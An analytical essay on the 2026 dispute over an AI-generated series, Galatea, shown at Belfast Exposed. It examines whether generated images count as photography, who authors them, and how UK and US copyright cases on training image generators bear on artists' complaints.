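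In March, Nicholl had called for AI regulation after reports of AI-generated content on Facebook and Instagram that sexualised disabled people. 4NI's *Alliance MLA Calls for AI Regulation Following Reports of Abusive Content* (2026) reports that she planned an amendment to the Justice Bill to ban the creation and possession of tools designed to produce sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Her proposal offered the Belfast objectors little because it would not cover a general-purpose generator like the one Sheridan used, however the developers had obtained its training data.

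The list of speakers leaned towards the institutions. Robb and Wylie ran the gallery and the course that had produced the exhibition. Sheridan was not on the list, nor was Austin, Harkin or anyone else billed as an objector. Mulholland may have spoken for artists who were angry with the gallery, and audience members may have given their own views.

Creative Bloq describes the event as a way to discuss the row in the open. The gallery's announcement promises a discussion of AI's influence on artists, audiences, education, copyright, creativity and public policy, but does not mention *Galatea*, Sheridan or the boycott. The four speakers had one hour to cover all six subjects. The announcement predates the event and does not report what people said. Creative Bloq's article, published four days after the event, quotes none of the speakers.

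Belfast Exposed did have a wider interest in the subject, although a gallery under attack has an obvious motive to turn a complaint about its own conduct into a conversation about society. Belfast Exposed's *Irish Photo Network Symposium* (2026) advertises a free event with three panel discussions on questions including AI, disinformation and ethics. The event was part of a cross-border programme called *Altered Images*, and the contributors came from the gallery, the festival, Source Magazine and Photo Museum Ireland.

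### Difficult subjects and difficult methods

Robb told the BBC that *Galatea* was satirical and controversial. In Creative Bloq's summary, the gallery refuses to show only comfortable work. The gallery's page for the panel similarly describes galleries as places for "difficult conversations".

This principle rightly protects artists from having a work turned down merely because its subject will upset people. But it does not oblige a gallery to show any particular upsetting work, and every gallery turns down far more than it hangs. It also does not answer the objectors, who objected to how Sheridan had made the images. Neither news site mentions anyone taking offence at the mockery of a man who wants an obedient girlfriend.

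If a photographer secretly took pictures of hospital patients for a series about the loss of privacy, a gallery would still ask whether the patients had agreed, however difficult and important the subject. Objectors can reasonably ask why the artists whose pictures were used to train an image generator should matter less. The gallery could reply that the two cases differ greatly, because the patients suffer a direct intrusion while any one picture contributes only minutely to what a generator learns. That may be right, but it is an argument about scraping, and the gallery has to make it even if the work is challenging.

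*Galatea* is a harder case than the hospital because Sheridan was using image generators to ask what they do to ideas about women. People can judge such images better if they have seen some. An objector could answer that a gallery can hold the conversation without hanging the work, as Belfast Exposed did on 30 July. The gallery could reply that two members of the Assembly might not have come to talk about AI and art if an exhibition hadn't annoyed people first.

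That last reply justifies too much, though it is appealing. Creative Bloq remarks that *Galatea* is just the kind of piece that makes people argue in the foyer, and that starting such arguments is practically the gallery's job. But if an argument were enough to justify a choice, every complaint would count in the gallery's favour and no choice could be a mistake.

Praise for the images would not have satisfied people who disliked how they were made, either. In Scientific American, researchers describe experiments on attitudes to AI art. They were surprised to find that people who had learned how an image was created did not consider it more morally acceptable when they heard it had been a success. This suggests that many people judge the method separately from the result. However, the experiments concerned AI art in general and did not test satire aimed at AI, which some people might forgive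 more readily.

Arts organisations routinely select work by how it was made. "We have to take a stand," Jonathan Brennan told the AFP news agency in The Star's report on the Vault market's ban on AI-generated art, and the market went ahead with the ban in place. A photography gallery also selects by method when it turns away an oil painting, however provocative the painting is. A rule against AI-generated images would set a limit on the gallery's remit, and calling it censorship would be an exaggeration.

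Removing a work already on the wall is a more serious step. The gallery had agreed to show a graduate's work, and visitors had been seeing it since the start of June. It could have decided never to exhibit AI-generated images again and still kept its word to Sheridan. The case for showing difficult work is therefore quite persuasive against the demand for removal, but much less so against a request that the gallery explain its choice or adopt a policy for future shows.

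May ends the Creative Bloq article by calling the gallery's duty to show difficult work and the artists' anger about scraping "two truths sitting at right angles to each other". But the two conflict whenever a gallery has to decide whether to show a particular picture. The gallery then has to give one of them more weight, and it owes the people it decides against a reason.

### Criticising image generators with an image generator

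The obvious objection to *Galatea*, that an artist who worries about AI should not use it, is a weak argument against the work's message. A smoker who warns people about cigarettes is still right about them, and plenty of people criticise social media on social media because that is where the users are. Sheridan had more choice than they do, however, because he had just completed a photography course and could have staged his scenes with two actors, a cardboard box and a bulldog.

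A staged version would have kept the jokes and the story, but the compliant girlfriend and the man who unpacks her would not have been products of AI. Some artists consider that connection between subject and medium essential. In the Big Issue, an artist who works with photography and has spent several years investigating AI-generated images cites the filmmaker Hito Steyerl's term for them, "mean images". "Mean" refers to an average, because the generator approximates society's view of itself, but it can also suggest mediocrity or unkindness. If generated images are such averages, making them and examining them closely is a way to study the society that supplied the training data.

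Jim Brogden argues along similar lines in the University of Leeds article *Faculty researcher introduces concept of 'rephotography' to examine how AI 'sees' images*. He describes generated images as full of the biases and gaps in their training data, and regards the practice he calls rephotography as a "critical mirror" for the system's visual assumptions. The article illustrates the idea with outputs from four intermediate steps in the image generator Midjourney, so a viewer can see the image develop into one version of a scene. Visitors to *Galatea* could not do this because it has only finished pictures.

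Artists have long turned borrowed images against their makers. In 1932 the German artist John Heartfield combined a photograph of Hitler giving a speech with a chest X-ray and filled the gullet with gold coins, to suggest that rich backers were paying for the words. Few people would say that Heartfield should have drawn Hitler from scratch. But an objector can point out that Heartfield used the image of the man he was attacking, whereas *Galatea* does not target the photographers and illustrators whose work trained the generators. They are closer to bystanders, and some of them share Sheridan's fears about AI and employment.

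Critical use may also help the thing it criticises. The Big Issue article quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford's remark that slop is fuel as well as waste. For example, people post generated pictures online, where developers may later collect them as training data. An artist may also pay for a subscription and add to the usage figures that a company shows its investors. One graduate project contributes very little in these ways, and anyone who objected to it on that basis alone would also have to object to a great deal of ordinary office work.

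The objectors have a stronger argument about status. A respected photography gallery has limited wall space, so showing AI-generated images there suggests to the public that this is an acceptable way to make pictures for exhibition, even if the caption is critical of AI. The gallery would answer that visitors can read the captions and that a satire on AI is unlikely to promote it. Which effect was stronger depends on whether people left *Beneath the Surface* more or less at ease with AI-generated images. A short questionnaire at the door in June would have given some idea.

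## Whether AI-generated images belong in a photography gallery

The dispute over *Galatea* conflated three questions: whether an AI-generated image is a photograph, whether the person who made it is its author, and whether a photography gallery may show it anyway. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, the Berlin artist Boris Eldagsen, best known for insisting that AI-generated images are not photographs, exhibited one at a photography festival in March 2025.

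### Light from a real scene

The case against calling AI-generated images photographs starts from the idea that a photograph is a trace of a real scene, much as a footprint is a trace of a foot. Light from the scene enters a camera and changes a film or sensor. One test for such a trace goes back to the philosopher Kendall Walton's essay *Transparent Pictures* (1984). A painter who fails to notice a dog in the corner of a room will leave it out, but a photographer who misses the dog will find it in the print later, because the photograph depends on what was in the room and not on what the photographer believed was there.

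One of the *Galatea* pictures shows a bulldog asleep on a sofa, but making it did not require a real sleeping bulldog. Unless Sheridan gave the generator a picture of a real dog to work from, no particular animal affected the result. The images are therefore not photographs under the trace definition, even though they look like them. The media scholar Liv Hausken recommends calling this photographic look photorealism and treating it separately from photography, according to Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2025) in *Generative AI in Documentary Photography*.

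The Spanish artist Joan Fontcuberta disagrees, and proposes the term "algorithmic photography" in *Immagini Latenti*, a book published in Italy in March 2026. Fontcuberta argues that because image generators were trained on billions of photographs, their output derives from photography and could count as second-generation photography. Fontcuberta adds that digital cameras did not need a new noun either, since people just put "digital" in front of the old one.

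Eldagsen and Astray (2026), in *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta's Algorithmic Photography*, answered the book passage by passage. Eldagsen replies that an image generator reproduces the style of photographs but not their physical connection to an event. Miles Astray, an artist who works with photography and writing, points out that adding the adjective "digital" to "photography" was enough because digital cameras still captured light. He also asks whether a photograph of a painting would then be a second-generation painting.

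Fontcuberta is right that light from real scenes contributed to *Galatea* through the training data. But that link is too weak to justify calling it a photograph in the usual sense. Even a photocopy of a photograph of a dog shows where the dog was lying, whereas a generated image preserves no such information about any one scene.

### Staged, combined and cameraless pictures

Sheridan's defenders can also point to recognised photography that does not record an ordinary event, such as tableau photography, the tradition invoked in the caption to *Galatea*. The story in a staged photograph is invented, but the actors and furniture were really in front of the camera. Staging therefore shows that a photograph can tell a fiction, but not that it can be made without a scene. Havlin (2023), in *How AI raises new as well as age-old questions about 'documentary' photography*, recalls the long argument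 over whether Robert Capa staged *The Falling Soldier*, a picture from the Spanish Civil War, and the 2016 allegation that Steve McCurry had moved objects in some photographs. Both disputes were about honesty, not about whether the pictures were photographs.

Combined pictures are a better precedent. Rejlander's crowded scene never existed as a whole. In the late 1870s Francis Galton went further and exposed several people's portraits on one plate to produce an average face that belonged to nobody. A generated image is more like Galton's composites than a snapshot. Galatea's face differs from both men's work because no one can list its sitters. Galton could name his, and replacing one of eight would have changed the face. Each part of Rejlander's scene is likewise a trace of a model who posed for it.

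The comparison does expose a weakness in the trace definition. If a photographer lets software invent half the sky, the picture is only partly a trace, and the definition sets no limit on how much can be invented before the picture stops being a photograph.

Photographs can be made without a camera, so the Belfast complaint that nobody used one does not by itself exclude AI-generated images. In the 1840s Anna Atkins laid seaweed on light-sensitive paper and left it in the sun, producing images that are still traces of real things. Chemigrams, which Pierre Cordier developed from 1956, are a harder case because they have no scene. He made them by putting substances such as varnish and oil on photographic paper and moving it between developer and fixer. The Victoria and Albert Museum still included his work in a 2010 exhibition of camera-less photography, so institutions have not always insisted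 on a trace. But the case for calling Cordier's work photography is that it uses photographic paper and chemistry, and an image generator uses neither.

### From a refused prize to an imagined Russia

Eldagsen raised the issue in early 2023 with *The Electrician*, an AI-generated black-and-white image of two women in the style of an old portrait, which won the Creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards. He declined the prize and told the organisers how he had made the image. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not photography*, he told the audience at the London ceremony that AI-generated images and photographs were "different entities" and should not compete for such an award.

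In 2024 Astray did the reverse, entering a real photograph of a flamingo whose head is out of sight in the AI category of another competition, the 1839 Awards. The photograph won, and the organisers then disqualified it. Eldagsen later concluded that the institutions judging the images had no coherent way to tell AI images from photographs, so trust has to rest on knowing who made a picture and how. Both cases depended on the judges not knowing this. Eldagsen's stunt is a poor parallel for *Galatea* because Belfast Exposed and its visitors knew who had made the work and how.

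Carl De Keyzer's case raised a different problem. The Belgian documentary photographer made a series of AI-generated images of Russia at home after its invasion of Ukraine upset his travel plans. ABC News' *A photographer created ‘fake’ images of Russia* (2024) reported that he was unprepared for the consequences and was losing his biggest fans. People who follow a documentary photographer expect the photographer to have visited the real places in the pictures, an expectation that could not apply to images of a robot's love life in the near future.

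De Keyzer used a generator because he lacked access to his subject. Havlin reports that the American photojournalist Michael Christopher Brown had already given the same reason in 2023 for *90 Miles*, a series about Cubans who cross the sea to Florida, which Brown described as an "AI reporting illustration experiment". Sheridan did not have this justification, because he could have staged his scenes.

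Martinez and colleagues interviewed six documentary photographers and concluded that generated images fail to depict lived experience when they replace documentary photographs. They saw more potential in speculative pictures and in letting members of a community illustrate their own accounts. They also found that the technology damages the credibility of photographers who use it. Six people are a small sample, but the distinction between these uses seems sound, and it makes *Galatea* easier to defend.

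### What competitions, festivals and museums accept

The big competitions have since decided to exclude AI-generated images, after some hesitation. In 2023 World Press Photo, the main international photojournalism contest, planned to allow generative AI in its Open Format category if camera photography remained central to the entry. Photographers protested, and within days the organisers extended their ban to that category, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023).

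World Press Photo's 2026 contest required a picture made with a camera in a single frame, according to its *What counts as manipulation*. It barred generative fill, photomontage, multiple exposures, stitched panoramas and staging that misleads the viewer. It allowed some use of AI tools that reduce noise or adjust levels, but no AI enlargers, because these add detail that the camera never captured. Phone pictures qualified only if taken in the standard mode. Dewis notes in *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* that this rule excludes a good deal of ordinary, honest photography. The ban on generated images continues in the 2027 contest, according to World Press Photo's *Frequently asked questions*.

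The Sony awards allow much more manipulation but have equally strict rules against generators. Entrants in 2026 and 2027 may alter a picture if they describe the changes, but it must start as an analogue or digital photograph. The World Photography Organisation's *Series competition* states that "Computer generated content cannot be the origin of the Entry", and the organisers may ask to see the original file. PetaPixel's *Sony World Photography Awards Makes Changes for its 20th Annual Photo Contest* (2026) reports that they have also added a category for 2027 that is open to mixed-media projects about the past. Leaving dates aside, Rejlander's combined scene would meet Sony's origin rule but fail World Press Photo's single-frame rule, while *Galatea* would fail both.

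Other competitions penalise the use of AI or check entries for it. The World Photographic Cup, a contest between national teams, gives a two-year ban to entrants caught using AI-created elements in its 2027 edition, according to its *The catchy Categories 2027*. The British camera retailer LCE Group explains in its *AI Policy v1* (2026) how it verifies entries to its own competition, and concedes that no single method can establish an image's origin with absolute certainty.

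Festivals and museums have more freedom. The Belfast Photo Festival addresses its open call to "photographers and lens-based artists" and welcomes any subject, concept or approach. The call describes the people it wants more than the pictures, so it is unclear whether a photographer could submit AI-generated images. Comparable written rules for museum exhibitions are hard to find, since museums usually choose work piece by piece. London's National Portrait Gallery displayed AI-generated images by the artist Es Devlin in June 2026, as May (2026) reported in *The National Portrait Gallery is hosting AI portraits*, but it collects portraits in many media and so did not have to decide whether Devlin's were photographs.

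All this is good evidence that photography's professional bodies accept something like the trace definition. It is weaker evidence about what a gallery should do. Competition organisers have to compare entries on fair terms, and organisers of press photography contests also vouch for the winning images as records of events, but neither concern applied to *Galatea*.

### Who is the author of a prompted image?

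The Digital Camera World writer who defended Sheridan sees prompting and graphic design as different ways to reach the same goal. In the writer's view, someone who describes an idea well enough for the software to produce it ends up with much the same result as if they had built the picture in Photoshop. The writer doubts that *Galatea* is the best example, however, and has been more impressed by AI-generated videos.

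An obvious objection to treating the person who writes the prompt as the image's author is that prompting resembles commissioning. A patron may tell a painter exactly what to put in a portrait, reject sketches and insist on changes, but the painter is still the author. A designer using Photoshop decides where each shape goes, whereas an image generator determines thousands of such details by itself, and the user does not make them by approving them afterwards.

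The comparison with a patron and a painter is weakened by the fact that a painter is a person with intentions who can claim the picture, while an image generator is not. But this doesn't make the person who writes the prompt the author, since the picture might have no author. Selection is a stronger objection to the comparison, because photographers also leave much of a picture to the world and then choose one frame from hundreds. A photography student quoted in the University of Suffolk's *AI photography inspired by dementia forms student’s University exhibition* works similarly, turning experiences and feelings into prompts and rejecting most of the results until one "produces a sense of recognition".

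Choosing is a creative act, but someone who chooses among pictures they did not make is usually the author only of the selection. An artist who arranges found photographs in a book is the author of the book but not of each photograph. The same seems about right for *Galatea*. Sheridan is plainly the author of the story, the captions and the series. How far he is the author of a particular picture depends on how much of it he determined.

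### Copyright in the *Galatea* images

UK copyright law, which applies in Northern Ireland, offers Sheridan two possible routes to protection. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains both. If a person used AI as a tool and the picture expresses that person's own creativity, it is an ordinary artistic work, normally protected for the author's life plus 70 years. The work must be the author's own intellectual creation and reflect the author's creative choices, a test the Court of Appeal restated in 2023 in *THJ v Sheridan* (a dispute over trading software that involved a different Sheridan).

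If the picture has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 may apply. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protection lasts 50 years. The government thinks this will usually be the person who typed the prompt if the image came from a general-purpose generator. Ministers introduced the rule in 1988 to encourage investment in AI, and also had weather maps and statistical data in mind.

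Section 9(3) covers only original works that have no human author, but the modern test of originality is whether a work shows a human's personal touch. Read literally, these conditions might never be met together. The government doubts that a court would read the section that way, since Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but no judge has yet explained how a picture could be both original and wholly machine-made.

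In March 2026 the government proposed to abolish this protection unless evidence of its value emerged, and to keep copyright for works that people make with AI's help. In its online survey, 78 per cent of those who answered the question opposed keeping the protection, though fewer than half of all respondents to the consultation addressed the subject. OpenAI told the government that it claims no copyright in its generators' output and would be unaffected by repeal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Copyright and AI* (2026), judged that repeal was likely, though not immediately. On 13 October the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take.

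In the United States, copyright protects only human creative choices. The US Copyright Office has nonetheless registered hundreds of works that contain AI-generated material. Applicants must disclose this material if there is more than a trivial amount, and describe what the human author contributed. In January 2025 the Office concluded that, with the generators then available, prompts alone did not give users enough control to be authors of the output. It accepted that someone could get protection by creatively arranging or modifying generated material. By contrast, a Chinese court in *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun* protected an AI-generated image because the user's prompts had determined certain details.

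Sheridan would therefore probably have rights in the *Galatea* pictures in the UK by one route or the other, at least until Parliament repeals section 9(3). In the US, the captions and the sequence would be easier to protect than any single image. He could not own the idea of a robot girlfriend in a box in either country, because copyright protects only the expression of an idea. In *AI has no copyright?*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) describes a new trend of social media users taunting AI artists by saying they will copy their work because it has no copyright, and gives the example of a popular video about a character with an umbrella. Anyone in Belfast who copied *Galatea* on that basis would be taking a legal risk.

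The law does not settle the artistic argument, however. Section 9(3) assigns an author only when a work has no human author, so that somebody holds the rights. So Sheridan's defenders could not cite it as proof that he created the images.

### Exclusion, labels and separate categories

A photography gallery could have reasons to show *Galatea* even if it is not photography and its author's contribution is uncertain. In the 2025 Berlin exhibition *RIVALS – Photography vs. Promptography*, part of the European Month of Photography, Eldagsen and Astray displayed *The Electrician* and the flamingo together. "Promptography" is Eldagsen's name for anything made with a prompt, so visitors could tell from the title that they were looking at two different things. Belfast Exposed has also spent years questioning photographic truth, which makes image generators relevant to its work. For *Post Truth*,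 the gallery's 2019 graduate show, Professor Wylie wrote of a new normal that was "undefined, abstract, and make believe", according to an essay on the Belfast Exposed website.

Belfast Exposed could still exclude AI-generated images by copying Sony's rule that every picture must start as a photograph. This would keep scarce wall space for people who use cameras, and visitors would know what to expect. The rule would have excluded *Galatea*, whatever the merits of its satire, and it would have been easy to enforce because Sheridan hid nothing. A photographer who secretly generated half a landscape would be much harder to catch, though the gallery could ask for original files, as Sony does. An exclusion rule therefore falls most heavily on artists who are open about using AI, which is the wrong result if a gallery is mainly worried about deception.

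Labelling deals with deception directly. UK law does not require it, although respondents to the government's consultation broadly agreed with the principle. Many wanted simple labels for wholly AI-generated material and more nuanced ones for work where AI had only assisted. Ministers had planned a taskforce on labelling with an interim report in autumn 2026, and in October the committee wrote to ask whether that was still coming.

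*Galatea* had largely met this standard already. The gallery called it an "AI based photographic work", and the caption reprinted by Creative Bloq refers to "AI generated imagery". The word "photographic" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the images look like photographs or that Sheridan started with photographs. Barakeh's website uses the same word for the pictures made from asylum seekers' testimonies, where the ambiguity matters more. "AI-generated images, made without a camera" would have been clearer, and the label could have named the software. But nobody who read the existing text could have thought the robot girlfriend was a real woman in a box.

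Images often lose their labels when they are copied. Havlin describes *Exhibit A-i*, a set of AI-generated images based on 300 hours of interviews with refugees whom Australia had detained offshore, where cameras were banned. Its makers planned to place the images in stock libraries next to real photojournalism, and the humanitarian consultant Jess Crombie thought this was where things would get "a bit murky". A *Galatea* picture copied without its label would do less damage, because it could not serve as false evidence of anything.

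The same project shows how separate categories can work. Its makers entered it as documentary photography in the 2023 D&AD awards, a design and advertising competition. The jury decided that giving it a documentary prize would undermine documentary photographers, so it moved the work to conceptual photography and shortlisted it there. This was a sensible answer to unfair competition, and it let the jury keep a project it admired. But the work was still classed as photography, which Eldagsen would presumably not accept.

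In a gallery, a separate category would mean a separate room or exhibition. *Galatea* could have been shown in its own room with an explanation at the door, and the other eight graduates might have preferred that. But the show had no prizes, and a wish for neat categories is not a good enough reason to single out one graduate in a year-group show. Going by Creative Bloq's report of their view, a separate room would not have satisfied Austin and Harkin either, because it would still have been part of a photography gallery.

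## Training on artists' work without permission, and lost income

Some of the anger at Belfast Exposed would have remained even if everyone had agreed to call *Galatea* photography. According to Creative Bloq, the artists' main objection was that developers train generative AI on data scraped from the web, including pictures, without permission from the people who made them or payment to them. By this argument, the image generators' output now competes with those people for work, and a gallery that exhibits the output endorses how it was made. Someone could accept this criticism of the developers and still think the gallery did nothing wrong.

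The scraping is well established, at least for the generators whose training data became public. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, admitted in a London court case that the main English-language part of the LAION list included about 12.3 million pictures from the photo agency Getty Images. That part has some 2.3 billion entries, so roughly one in 190 was Getty's. The judge declined to say how many of Getty's pictures the company trained on, because filters may have removed some, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

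It is less certain that this applies to *Galatea*, because the software Sheridan used is unknown. Creative Bloq states that it was trained on scraped, uncredited work. That is probably right, since most popular generators were trained this way, but a few developers trained theirs mainly on licensed pictures.

The claim that artists did not consent also needs some qualification, because some pictures on the web are out of copyright and others were released by their makers for anyone to use. Many professional photographers had already signed their rights over to an agency. But no developer asked the makers of billions of pictures for permission, and a photographer who puts a portfolio online to attract clients has not agreed to help build a tool that clients can use instead of hiring a photographer.

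### What developers copy, and where

The LAION list contains links and captions, not pictures. To train on it, a developer has to download each picture, which makes a copy, and usually stores the collection on rented servers. The computers load the pictures into memory during training. Afterwards, the developer can delete the collection and the generator will still work.

Copyright owners can normally stop other people from copying their work, and a downloaded picture is a copy in the ordinary sense. But copyright is territorial, so the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 restricts copying done in the UK. If a developer downloads a Belfast photographer's pictures to a server in the United States, American law decides whether that was allowed, even if the developer has its head office in London and sells the generator to people in Belfast.

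In the UK, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. American law has a broader and vaguer defence called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

An early version of Stable Diffusion was too small to store all the pictures it was trained on. It took up about four gigabytes, or two bytes for each of its two billion training pictures, while even a small thumbnail needs several thousand. It did store a few. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures repeated most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each one's caption, and found about a hundred near-identical copies. A photograph that appeared on the web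 once is very unlikely to be recoverable in this way. Its maker's complaint is about unpaid use, and usually not about a stored copy.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

The main UK court case on these questions began in 2023, when Getty sued Stability AI. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training on its pictures, that some of Stable Diffusion's output also infringed it, and that scraping the pictures infringed Getty's database rights. It also complained that some generated images carried imitations of the Getty and iStock watermarks, which are trade marks.

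Getty dropped much of its case against Stability shortly before closing submissions in June 2025. It gave up the training claim because it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK, and the output claim because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples. The database claim fell with the other two. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that the case therefore ended without a finding on whether training needs a licence, which it was supposed to settle.

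Getty was left with an argument about imports. Under the 1988 Act, it can be unlawful to import or distribute an "infringing copy", which includes an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in the UK would have involved unlicensed copying. People in the UK had downloaded it, perhaps millions of times.

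On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" could be something intangible, such as software, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. She contrasted Stable Diffusion with a memory chip in an earlier case, which had been an infringing copy for the short time it held part of a copied game. Exposure to Getty's pictures had changed Stable Diffusion's settings, but on the agreed facts those settings had never stored the pictures. Getty won only on some of its watermark claims, and the judge called those findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

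The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import argument in December, saying that reasonable lawyers could differ about it and that no court had considered it before. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later say she had ruled on them, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The appeal went ahead in 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing. The appeal concerns imports and leaves open whether training in the UK would be lawful.

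Even a complete victory for Getty might not have affected *Galatea*. The judge found that people who used Stable Diffusion through Stability's website imported nothing, because the software stayed on servers abroad and only the pictures reached the UK. Most people use image generators this way. If Sheridan did too, the import rule would not apply to the generator he used, whatever the Court of Appeal decides about downloads.

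The Munich regional court reached nearly the opposite result in a case about music, finding the American company Suno liable to GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges were prepared to rule on training that took place in the United States, and applied American law to it. They also held that Suno's software contained copies of songs, and compared it to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound but is still a copy.

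The two decisions conflict on the law, though they rest on different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the songs, whereas Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its pictures. A photographer with evidence that a generator had memorised a particular picture would therefore have a better case in London than Getty did.

### The American cases

By late 2026 no American court had decided whether training an image generator on scraped pictures is fair use. The oldest case is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists brought in January 2023. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed their main theories to go forward, including the claim that the generator is itself an infringing copy. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, he treated these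 theories as depending on whether the artists' works exist inside the systems in some form, and left that question for later.

The trial was originally due to start on 8 September 2026. In January the artists asked to amend their complaint again, and they still planned to seek permission to represent a whole class of artists, according to the *Andersen v Stability AI Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). At Andersen's request, the judge then moved the hearing at which he could decide the case without a trial from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit* (2026).

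The film studios' case against Midjourney has better-funded claimants and more striking pictures as evidence. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and the court has since joined a similar case by Warner Bros. to theirs. The studios object that Midjourney copied their characters for training and that it supplies subscribers with new pictures of them. The complaint set Midjourney's versions of characters such as Yoda beside the originals. Midjourney replied that training is fair use, as PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025) reported.

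Midjourney and the studios spent much of 2026 arguing about evidence. In June the court refused to make the studios hand over the prompts that had failed to produce their characters, according to the law blog post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). Those prompts could have indicated how hard the studios had to try to generate the characters. Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that the court also refused Midjourney's request for information about the studios' own use of AI, and that Midjourney had asked for a review.

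In July Midjourney asked for judgment on the claim that it is responsible for what its users make. The studios answered that a recent Supreme Court decision protecting internet providers does not cover a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). This should give the lawyers an unusually complete view of what a leading generator was trained on, though photographers won't be able to search the files for their own work.

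The studios could win without helping photographers much. Yoda is recognisable, so a picture of him can infringe copyright however the developer trained the generator. Photographs of Belfast streets seldom contain anything so distinctive, so their photographers depend on the claim about training. More of those claims are pending. Getty is also suing Stability in California, where a judge let most of its case proceed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reported that Evox Productions, a car photography company, has accused Stability, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its pictures.

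Courts have ruled both ways on training AI with text, which leaves the position of photographers unclear. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its AI on books it had bought (Wallis, 2025). Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for having downloaded books from pirate libraries. In September 2026, however, an appeals court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying from the publisher Thomson Reuters' legal database to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The company was building a rival research tool. The developer of an image generator can argue that the decision does not apply, because the generator makes new pictures and isn't a rival archive.

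Whether generators compete with artists matters in these cases because harm to the market counts against fair use. Judges disagree about what kind of harm qualifies. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write could lead to competing books. Days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that large numbers of machine-made works could well count as harm, but found that the authors had produced no real evidence of it. Law360's *IP Notebook* still described the theory as unsettled in September 2026.

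### What London and Stormont can change

The UK government consulted on copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025 and received 11,520 responses, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*. The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* lists the consultation's four options: do nothing, strengthen copyright, let developers copy anything for training, or let them copy anything unless its owner had opted out. Ministers preferred the last option.

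Artists had practical reasons to dislike an opt-out. It makes them responsible for keeping their own pictures out of training. A photographer can add a notice to her own website, but not to the copies that newspapers, clients and strangers have posted elsewhere. An opt-out would also not affect existing generators.

In its report of 18 March 2026, the government dropped its earlier preference without adopting another. According to Mishcon de Reya, it now plans to gather more evidence and watch other countries before making further proposals. A House of Lords committee had just called for licensing to come first and for developers to disclose what they train on. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* found little as concrete in the government's report. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that anyone who copies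 protected work for commercial AI training in the UK still needs a licence.

On paper that is what the Belfast objectors want, but it protects them very little in practice because developers can train abroad and sell the result in the UK. A duty to disclose training data would probably help photographers more than a stricter rule on copying, because they could at least find out whom to ask for payment. The duty would have to apply to every generator sold in the UK.

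The two members of the Northern Ireland Assembly on the gallery's panel could do little about any of this directly. Intellectual property is a reserved matter under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, so the Assembly can legislate on it only with the consent of the Secretary of State, a UK government minister. The Assembly has never had its own copyright policy, and a separate regime for Northern Ireland would be hard to operate. But it controls arts funding, and could ask the Arts Council to require funded galleries to say which generator an artist used, or to have a policy on AI-generated work, without changing copyright law.

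### Have photographers and illustrators lost work?

The best-known British evidence comes from trade bodies' surveys of their members, carried out by the Association of Photographers and the Association of Illustrators. Many of the members who replied said they had lost work to generative AI.

Members choose whether to answer surveys like these, and those who have lost work have more reason to, so the results can overstate the share affected. Suppose an association has 2,000 members, of whom 400, or 20 per cent, have lost a job to AI. If 30 per cent of those 400 reply but only 10 per cent of the others do, the association receives 120 replies from people who have lost work and 160 from people who have not. The share in the survey results would then be 43 per cent.

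The other weakness is that photographers often have to guess why a job disappeared. Some clients tell them why, or send an AI-generated image and ask for something similar. Others stop calling, which also happens when a client cuts its budget or hires someone cheaper. A rise between surveys in the share who report losses could be due to a real fall in commissions, a different set of respondents, or a greater willingness to blame AI.

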